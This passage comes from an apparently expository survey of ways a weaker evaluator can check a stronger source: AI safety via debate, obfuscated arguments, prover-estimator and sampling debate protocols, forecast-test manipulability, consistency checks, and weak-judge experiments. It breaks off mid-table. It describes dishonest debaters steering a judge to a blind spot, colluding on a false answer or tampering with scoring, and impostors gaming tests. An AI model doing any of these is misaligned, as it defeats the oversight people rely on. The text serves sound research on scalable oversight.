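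Robustness is a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol of this kind can work for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. For example, if a single bad clause makes a contract unacceptable, the verifier has to check every clause.

Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people and following the majority could make many tasks robust. This helps with careless answers, but it doesn't solve the problem of the single bad clause. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and ten lawyers judge each one. Changing six of the 10,000 answers is enough to reverse the judgement of one passage, and therefore the verdict on the contract. ε would have to be below 0.06%, so the verifier would need over 3,000 judgements, three times as many as if one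 lawyer read every passage. The protocol saves more work on questions about the contract as a whole, such as whether most passages are clear, provided the answer is not borderline.

Another of their protocols asks the oracle only one question and doesn't require robustness, but the oracle has to behave like a low-degree polynomial. A suitably encoded database can meet this condition, but a lawyer can't, because the verifier would have to ask about a random point of the polynomial, which corresponds to no actual passage.

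In all these protocols, the verifier can describe the computation, even if it can't carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that the verifier can't describe. For example, someone who wants a good economic policy can't give the prover a procedure for finding one, even a procedure that consults people at every step.

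## Letting two sources argue before a weak judge

A contract that one bad clause would spoil is hard to judge with a single prover, because the judge has to check every clause. A second source that has read the contract and gains by finding a fault can point to the bad clause, so the judge needs to read only that one. This is the idea behind *debate*, a protocol in which two sources argue about an answer before a weaker judge.

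In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Debate is a zero-sum game in which both sources see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. A full case would cover every consideration, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers, but the judge hears only the one line of argument on which the two sides still disagree. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was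 not the best answer.

### One path through the tree of arguments

Suppose the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time. It can settle questions in NP by checking an argument x from one source. If a second source may reply with y, the judge can settle whether there is an x that it would accept for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. The proof is short because a standard theorem already puts each of these problems in this alternating form, so one debater can make the "there is" choices and the other the "for every" choices.

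In Hex, for example, the debaters can settle whether the first player has a forced win by playing the game. The judge sees only one game and checks who won. If a forced win exists and the debater who claims it plays perfectly, that debater wins whatever the other does.

Counting works in a similar way. There are 31 primes from 0 to 127, but suppose Alice claims there are 32. The judge asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, say 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and rejects her claim. A range of 2^100 numbers would take only 100 rounds.

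Unlike sum-check, debate needs no polynomial, only the judge's verdict on the last step, so that step can be a matter of human judgement.

The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must inspect, which they call *debate query complexity*. Suppose a circuit with a billion gates computes the answer, each gate combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 30 bits that identify the gate, then its output and two inputs, for 33 bits in all. For s gates, the total is at most log₂ s + 3.

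To decide any problem that an efficient debate can decide, a judge provably needs to read only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits under any protocol, because a judge that reads k bits can choose among only about 2^k places to look. These results count only the bits the judge reads, and they assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

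The theorem has three premises. The debaters must be equally able, and strong enough to find the flaw in any false answer. At least one of them must be willing to argue for the truth. The judge must judge the final small step correctly.

### Will anyone argue for the truth?

The rules give each source a reason to expose flaws in the other's argument. They don't require either source to lie, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they accept that only experiments can show where this is true.

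The incentive disappears if both sources can win, for instance by tampering with the scoring software. It may also weaken during training. Two sources that have become honest get no practice at catching lies, so one could go back to lying and win for a while. And if the sources care about something other than winning, they could agree on a false answer, leaving the judge no dispute to follow.

### Obfuscated arguments

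A willing and equally able opponent may still be unable to refute a lie. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob may be certain that the claim is false, but he has to name the flawed step and has a 1% chance of picking it, while the judge sees each step as 99% likely to be correct.

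Suppose Alice's 100-step argument contains one error, and Bob can only guess where it is. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob's challenge fails, she wins 99% of the time. If the judge instead takes Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, Bob can defeat any true 100-step argument by making the same claim. When each step needs another 100 steps to support it, Bob's chance of guessing the right step falls to 1 in 10,000.

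*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two large, secret primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. Alice still claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. To show which range she is wrong about, Bob would have to find a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible. The judge could run the test here, so the example is a model for questions that have no such test. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factor.

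### Writing out every step

One solution is to forbid arguments that nobody can check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob predicts what a person would think of each step and names one that fails, and the judge checks that step. An honest Bob needs little more time than it would take to carry out the reasoning himself, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

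People often disagree, so another version has Alice state how likely a person is to agree with each step. For example, suppose the debaters are reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people, and Alice loses if the result is too far from 75%.

This works only if small errors in the stated probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If none of them is wrong by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion must not change by more than K × δ, for some fairly small K. The number of people to poll grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but the constants in the proof are so large that even K = 1 implies tens of millions of judgements.

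A complete argument that people could check may also take a great deal of work to produce, or may not exist. To defend a large program, Alice would have to document why every part of it works and answer every plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable source might reach conclusions that have no checkable argument of manageable length.

### Estimating where the error might be

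*Prover-estimator debate* lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. Bob, the estimator, never has to find an error. He only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. The closer his estimate is to her answer, the more she earns.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely each combination is.
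3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim was too high, too low or about right. If she named a direction, she gains if his new estimates imply a value that differs from the old one in that direction, and loses if it differs in the other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was off in the direction she named.

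The rewards grow from round to round, so Bob can't profit by lying for most of the debate and becoming truthful near the end.

Against the false argument with 100 steps, Bob can say that the claim is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 3. Whichever step she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate for it is wrong by only one percentage point. Since her reward is proportional to his error, she earns almost nothing.

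In general, Bob needs estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. This is essentially the outcome indistinguishability described earlier, with Alice as the test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce such estimates with little more computing power than Alice uses, provided that she makes only a few subclaims at a time. Bob has to consider every combination of answers to the subclaims, and 100 subclaims would have 2^100 combinations, so Alice would have to split a long argument into stages. The proof constructs Bob's strategy from the right answers, which he doesn't have, so it shows that a good strategy exists, but training would have to find one.

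### What stability rules out

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true argument. Even if all 100 steps are right, he can say that the claim is false and that each step is 99% likely to be right. He is wrong about the claim, but his estimate for any step Alice picks is off by only one percentage point.

An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small ρ. When a conclusion depends on all 100 steps of an argument, ρ is 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure. But if the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

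Long mathematical proofs fail this condition, as do contracts that one bad clause would spoil. Unless Alice can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the safer kind of error, because Bob can still defeat false claims when the argument is unstable. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

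The guarantee is weaker than in the earlier protocols because it holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that removes some of these weaknesses. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each one is true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or draw one subclaim at random and continue the debate on it. A person judges the last subclaim.

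Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support a statistical method, when no more than half do. She must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it, so if Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one. If she claims instead that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single false one could reverse the majority, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. He can object that this argument is too sensitive to a single error.

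For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is ρ, the same number as in prover-estimator debate. He then draws subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1, and each draw picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

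After d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. Repeating the debate 191 times raises that to at least 95%. Checking the whole tree would require about 970,000 judgements.

This guarantee applies to each question separately. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Bob only needs to know how the argument fits together, not whether any subclaim is true.

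The protocol is *instance-optimal*. Li and colleagues prove that for any tree of claims in which each step has sensitivity at least ρ, no method that treats human judgement as a black box can succeed with substantially fewer than ρ^d checks. The protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, and the robustness that Chen and colleagues require for a single prover is a special case of the same condition. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, but nobody can inspect a human judge's reasoning the way they can read a program's code.

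### A judge with one blind spot

Even if the problem of obfuscated arguments were solved, debate would still depend on the premise about the judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as separate requirements.

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting example believes that 91 is prime but makes no other mistakes. Alice claims that there are 32 primes and, at every split, puts the extra one in the half that contains 91. All her other counts are true, so every valid objection leads to 91, where the judge sides with her. This judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers but still gets the answer wrong in every debate. If the judge instead made mistakes at random, once in 128 judgments, Alice would win only one debate in 128. Following a single path saves the judge work, but it also lets a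 dishonest debater steer the debate to a question the judge gets wrong.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that juries might reduce the risk. They consider it crucial that a jury be reliable in the worst case, on any claim a debater could steer towards, and not just accurate on average.

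Such errors can occur even when the facts are not obscure. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the related point that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

The mathematical case for juries goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If 11 jurors are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is wrong 20% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives a formula for the cases in between. With K jurors who each have an error rate ε, and an average correlation c between their errors, the variance of the proportion who are wrong is

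ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)c] / K

If the jurors' errors are independent, this falls towards zero as the jury grows. But if ε is 20% and c is one half, it is 0.16 for one juror and never falls below 0.08 as jurors are added.

A debater looking for a weak point mainly needs a question that a majority of the jurors would get wrong. Three jurors whose only mistakes are to take 87, 91 and 119 respectively for primes are always right as a group, because two of them always outvote the third. If all three make the mistake about 91, adding jurors with the same education won't help. The judge therefore needs jurors who make different mistakes, and may not know how to find them. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) shows that when three or more jurors make independent errors, their pattern of agreement can narrow their accuracies to two possibilities without an answer key. The method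 can also signal that the errors are not independent.

### Final steps that the judge cannot understand

A judge may have no opinion about the last step because it uses concepts she lacks. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Alice claims that the first mistake in a very long proof is the step concluding that a certain "free functor" is unique. Bob points to three earlier statements: this functor is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. The judge can see that the conclusion follows even if she knows none of these terms. Alice can't then reject the earlier statements, because she has already said this step is the first mistake.

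This depends on having explicit rules for using the terms, and most concepts have none. Suppose two advisers argue before the tenth-century householder about whether a machine built from the drawing of an air conditioner would cool a room. If their dispute comes down to whether compressing air heats it, one of them can demonstrate the answer. But if it comes down to whether the electric motor is strong enough, and they have no motor to test, the householder may find that step as hard to judge as the original question.

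Some steps are hard even for experts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how strongly an experiment on one AI model bears on whether another is scheming. It argues that dividing a vague problem into parts may leave some parts just as vague, and that experts may disagree about them. A debater may also sometimes need a method of reasoning that is new to the judge, such as statistics for someone who has never encountered probability. The debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which Irving and colleagues think might be impossible.

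In such cases the judge should be able to leave the question open. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. For example, suppose a debate is limited to 100 moves and the question is who would win a certain game. Alice can claim that the game will last too long for the debate to settle the question. She then plays to prolong the game while Bob tries to win quickly, and if it is still going after 100 moves, she has defended her claim. A debater could similarly defend the claim that a question is beyond the judge by challenging the opponent to find a line of argument that ends in a step the judge can assess. But the judge has to recognise which steps she can't assess. She can do this when a step uses a word she doesn't know, such as "functor", but if she mistakenly believes that 91 is prime, she has no reason to doubt her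 assessment of a step that depends on it.

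## Judging a source by its track record

An evaluator that can't assess any step of an argument can still ask the source for predictions and see whether they come true. But experts often predict in probabilities, and a single outcome seldom shows that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, 30% may still have been the best possible forecast. So the evaluator has to judge the whole record, but an impostor who knows the test may be able to pass it without knowing anything about the weather.

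### Calibration

A common standard for such records is *calibration*. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days for which he forecast a 30% chance, on about 70% of the days for which he forecast 70%, and so on. To measure the error over T days, the evaluator can group the days by forecast and calculate

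K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |r(d) − d|

where n(d) is the number of days with forecast d, and r(d) is the fraction of those days on which it rained.

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid proved that a Bayesian who updates every day must be certain he will be calibrated, however bad his model is. Dawid found this disturbing, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. He concluded that a forecaster should treat his probabilities like the output of a statistical program, and change them if they clearly conflict with the facts.

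Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 90% for wet days and 10% for dry days has a calibration error of 10 percentage points, although his forecasts are far more informative. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, use this example to show that calibration is a weak standard.

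The *Brier score* ranks these two forecasters correctly. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.01. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score over calibration for identifying expertise. But an evaluator that looks at only one forecaster doesn't know what score to expect. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, nobody can reliably beat 0.25, so that score could belong to an expert or to someone who says 50% about everything. Foster and Vohra make the same point about a related score and conclude that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters but not for testing one.

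### How to look good without knowing anything

Suppose the evaluator checks only that the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test. He says 50% on the first day. After that, he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than one half, so after 100 days the averages agree to within half a percentage point, even if every forecast after the first was completely wrong.

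Calibration is harder to fake because it checks the 100% forecasts separately from the 0% forecasts. No fixed rule can guarantee it. For any such rule, there is a weather sequence in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is 50% or less, so the calibration error is always at least 50 percentage points. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) credits this argument to 1985 papers by Oakes and Dawid. It is essentially Putnam's construction, with the weather as the sequence.

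Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can escape this trap by choosing his forecasts partly at random, as long as nature has to settle the weather before it sees the day's random choice. He will then almost certainly become calibrated, whatever the weather does. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals turned the paper down on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the first report. Hart's own proof is short:

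1. Treat 1,000 days of forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who wants him to be miscalibrated. Allow only the forecasts 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices in it. He could work out each day's probability of rain and announce the nearest permitted forecast, which is at most 5 points away.
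3. The frequency of rain will also differ from these probabilities by luck. Over 1,000 days, luck adds at most 5 points to the calibration error on average, so the expected error is at most 10 points.
4. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game of this kind he must also have a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

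The last step is surprising because having a solution for each case doesn't usually mean that one solution works for every case. The theorem requires a finite game and players who can randomise. Reducing the expected error to 1/N takes at most N³ days, so reducing it to one percentage point takes at most a million. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but other researchers have since found simple procedures that an impostor could use.

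### Sandroni's theorem

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this result from calibration to a very wide range of tests. Suppose a test returns a pass or fail after a fixed number of days and *passes the truth*, meaning that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process produces the weather. Sandroni proved that someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the weather does.

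The proof uses the same game, with the forecaster trying to pass the test. If he knew nature's strategy, he could announce its probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes a correct forecast at least that often. This holds even if nature chooses at random among several processes, since such a choice is itself a process with definite probabilities. The minimax theorem then gives him one randomised strategy that works against everything nature might do. The result also covers the betting tests described earlier, if the source sets new odds each day and knows how the evaluator will bet.

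Threatening to punish failure doesn't help. Suppose ε is 5%, and the evaluator pays 1 for the forecasts but charges a fine of 10 if they fail. A true expert expects to gain at least 0.5, and the impostor can guarantee the same expected gain. A fine large enough to deter the impostor would also deter the expert. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), which studies contracts instead of tests, reaches a similar conclusion about experts whose only advantage is knowing which model is correct.

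A secret test is more promising. If the evaluator picks its test at random and the impostor knows the odds, he can prepare for the draw as he would for any single test. If he doesn't know the odds, he may fail, because no single strategy is safe against all such tests, as Olszewski and Sandroni show.

They also proved a theorem without the deadline, in which a test can reject a forecaster at any time, as long as it relies only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. The impostor can still bring his chance of passing as close to 1 − ε as he likes. In *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008), Eran Shmaya let the evaluator see an infinite record before deciding. The impostor can still pass any test in a very broad class, the Borel tests. If one accepts the axiom of choice, there are exceptions outside this class.

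An evaluator that only wants useful forecasts may not need to tell true experts from impostors. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) cites a result by Echenique and Shmaya that there is a test which true experts pass, and that a patient evaluator loses little by trusting an impostor who also passes it. This resembles the earlier result on decisions based on outcome indistinguishable predictors. But an impostor's forecasts only need the properties that the evaluator tests for. They may be far from the true probabilities, and using them for a decision that the test didn't cover may harm the evaluator.

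### Asking about events that did not happen

These theorems are about tests that use only the forecasts a source makes along the way. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) instead requires the source to give a complete theory at the start, with a probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never occur.

A simplified version of their test starts with a list of weather sequences that includes a continuation of every finite history, such as the list of all sequences in which it eventually stops raining for good. For each sequence, the evaluator picks a date late enough that, under the theory, the weather is very unlikely to follow the sequence up to that date and depart from it later. The evaluator rejects the theory if this happens for any sequence on the list. It chooses the dates so that these probabilities add up to at most ε, so a true theory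 passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

An impostor has to pick his theory by some lottery before he sees any weather. For any sequence on the list, some date is later than the corresponding date for nearly every theory he might draw. If the weather follows the sequence past that later date and then departs from it, he will almost certainly fail, so no lottery is safe against all possible weather.

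Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an impostor is likely to fail the test, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. The test may also take an extremely long time to catch an impostor. Few human experts could write down a complete theory, but an evaluator can run a computer program on any history. A test is more powerful when the evaluator can get the predictor's answers about invented cases, as the medical board can when it audits a risk-prediction program.

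### Limiting the possible processes

An evaluator might choose a benchmark theory and pass any source whose theory gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, shows that this test is easy to fake. An impostor picks one possible history at random, declares it impossible, and shares out its benchmark probability among all the others. His theory then gives every other history a higher probability than the benchmark does. Ten yes-or-no outcomes have 1,024 possible histories, so he passes about 99.9% of the time.

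The trick fails if the evaluator knows that the outcomes are tosses of a coin with a fixed heads rate and rejects any other kind of theory, because the impostor then has to name a rate. The evaluator can use the earlier bettor that spread its stake evenly over all heads rates as a benchmark. If 60 of 100 tosses came up heads, an expert who had named 60% would beat this benchmark, and an impostor who had guessed 75% would lose to it.

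Pomatto proves that a class of processes allows a test of this kind exactly when some prior over the class leads to forecasts that are very different from those of every process in the class. Coins with fixed rates qualify because an average over many rates is not a coin with a fixed rate. If the average were in the class, the impostor could announce it. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, consider a larger class, in which someone may first have chosen the coin's rate at random. This class contains the averages, so an impostor can again pass every finite test that passes the truth, and only an infinite record could expose him.

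Restricting the processes means assuming again that the truth lies in a known class, which is the assumption that caused the problem. Pomatto acknowledges that an evaluator with the wrong class will dismiss informed sources simply because their forecasts lie outside it. This is a serious flaw for an evaluator facing a source it can't represent, since it may have the most to learn from such sources.

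But the class can be very large. Pomatto shows that the evaluator can fix one benchmark process and admit every theory sufficiently far from it, and that no testable class is larger. The evaluator only has to calculate the probability that the announced theory and the benchmark each assigned to the outcomes, so it doesn't need to represent every theory in the class. It excludes only experts who would largely have agreed with the benchmark.

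### Comparing the source with the evaluator or a rival

Stewart uses the evaluator's own forecasts as the benchmark. The evaluator has a prior over possible processes and updates it as outcomes arrive. The source passes if its forecasts eventually give the outcomes a higher likelihood than the evaluator's do, and if the two sets of forecasts don't converge too quickly, meaning that the sum of the squared differences between them grows without limit. Without the second condition, an impostor could make risky forecasts until he was ahead by luck, then keep his lead by copying the evaluator's forecasts forever.

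The evaluator's prior gives an impostor zero probability of passing Stewart's test, even if he knows the prior. A true expert passes unless the evaluator quickly learns the right probabilities itself, in which case it hardly needs an expert. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to this test because a true expert doesn't pass for every process.

However, the guarantee depends on the prior. If the prior excludes the true process, a source might pass merely because it was less wrong than the evaluator. That would still be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the source knew the true probabilities. The evaluator also can't tell from a finite record whether a sum grows without limit, so in practice it would have to approximate the test.

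The evaluator can also compare two sources. Foster and Vohra describe results by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, comparing likelihoods can identify him after a fixed number of observations. An impostor can't prepare for this comparison if he doesn't know what his rival will predict, because the rival's forecasts act as a secret test. But if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can produce false forecasts that pass. The comparison therefore still relies on a form of the earlier assumption, that one of the forecasters knows the truth. An evaluator that only needs to predict nearly as well as the better forecaster can avoid this assumption with a method such as Hedge.

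### How much computing power an impostor needs

Sandroni's theorem shows that the impostor has a winning strategy, but not that he could compute it. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct tests that an evaluator can run quickly but that an impostor would need extraordinary computing power to be sure of passing.

In the factoring test, the evaluator reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of possible prime factors. The source fails only if the list is the correct factorisation and the source's forecasts, once the number had appeared, gave those factors a probability below ε. A true expert rarely fails, because factors with a true probability below ε rarely appear.

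To be sure of passing, an impostor would have to give the right factors a probability of at least ε, whatever number came up. He could then find the factors by sampling continuations from his own forecasts. With ε at 5%, this would take about 20 attempts on average. Factoring 8,051 is easy, but the same method would factor numbers with hundreds of digits. The evaluator only has to check that the listed factors are prime and multiply them, which is quick.

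A stronger test treats the outcomes as the transcript of an interactive proof, including the prover's messages and the verifier's random numbers. To pass, the source must have assigned a reasonable probability to the prover's messages whenever the verifier would have accepted the proof. An impostor that was sure to pass could act as the prover and so solve every problem in PSPACE.

Both arguments rest on unproved assumptions. An impostor with a fast way of factoring, such as a large quantum computer, could pass the factoring test. The PSPACE test depends on the weaker assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time. Factoring is in PSPACE, so this assumption is true if factoring is hard. A proof that factoring is hard would settle whether P equals NP, which was still an open question in late 2026. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis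 in October 2026 shows that a widely held belief about hardness can be wrong, but it doesn't contradict either assumption, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial.

Another of Fortnow and Vohra's results needs no such assumption. For any limit on the source's computing time, there is a test that no source within the limit can be sure of passing, though the test takes somewhat longer than that limit to run. The evaluator uses Putnam's construction to compute a sequence that defeats the source. If that sequence occurs, the source fails if it gave the sequence a probability below ε. If ε is 5%, five outcomes are enough, because the source has given them a probability of at most 1 in 32. But the evaluator needs more computing power than the source to run this test, so it can't be used to judge a more powerful one.

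These results also have little bearing on ordinary records. The factoring test can expose an impostor only if the outcomes encode a number and its factors, which daily rainfall is very unlikely to do. Fortnow and Vohra reply that a simple process could produce such outcomes by choosing two large primes at random and writing down their product followed by the primes. An evaluator that can choose what the source must predict could set up a process like this, but success would show only that the source could factor numbers or knew how the process chose the primes. Foster and Vohra conclude that an evaluator should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. An evaluator judging a much stronger source is nearly always in that position.

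### Catching a source in a contradiction

A track record is no help if the outcomes arrive too late or nobody can find out the right answers. The evaluator can still ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, a strong chess program should give equivalent positions the same evaluation, and the evaluator can check this even if it can't tell who is winning.

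Researchers found contradictions in AI systems' chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgments. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. The language model GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible because a record only changes when someone beats it. An AI model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

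In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a source gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing. If the source will trade at those odds, a trader can sell it one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the bill passes, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not the bill passes. Unlike the bets described earlier, these trades reveal an error before anyone knows the outcome. The researchers also found that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

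A contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one. Consistency proves much less, because a source can draw all its answers from one coherent but false picture of the world. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These forecasts would pass any consistency check, but comparing them with a few days of actual weather would probably show that they are wrong.

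## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger models

Debate theory assumes that the judge gets the last small step right. Experiments can test how often human and machine judges do, and whether hearing an argument helps them.

Researchers usually pick questions whose answers they already know and a judge that is less able than the model it assesses. Some judges answer without help. Others answer after a debate between two copies of the stronger model, or after *consultancy*, in which a single copy argues for one answer. The researchers then compare how often the judges are right in each condition.

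In most consultancy experiments, the researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would be right half the time, so this baseline is easy to beat. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses its own answer. If the consultant is right on 75% of questions, a judge that always accepts its answer will be too.

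### Evidence that only the debaters can see

The early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge couldn't see it. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help human judges. The next year, Julian Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between people beat consultancy, though debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate.

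These judges lacked the text, and debate gave them the relevant parts of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, covered mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge often has all the evidence. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question itself.

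The results from experiments where the judge can see the evidence matter more for an evaluator facing a source it can't represent. The householder with the drawing of an air conditioner already had the whole output, so a debater who read parts of it aloud would not have helped.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used newer models to study visible evidence. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees, and the two then argue before a weaker judge, which decides whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it believes to be false. They compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

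They scored judges by *macro-F1*, the average of a judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the proportion of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the proportion of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41%.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks for itself: consultancy, debate |
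|---|---|---|---|---|
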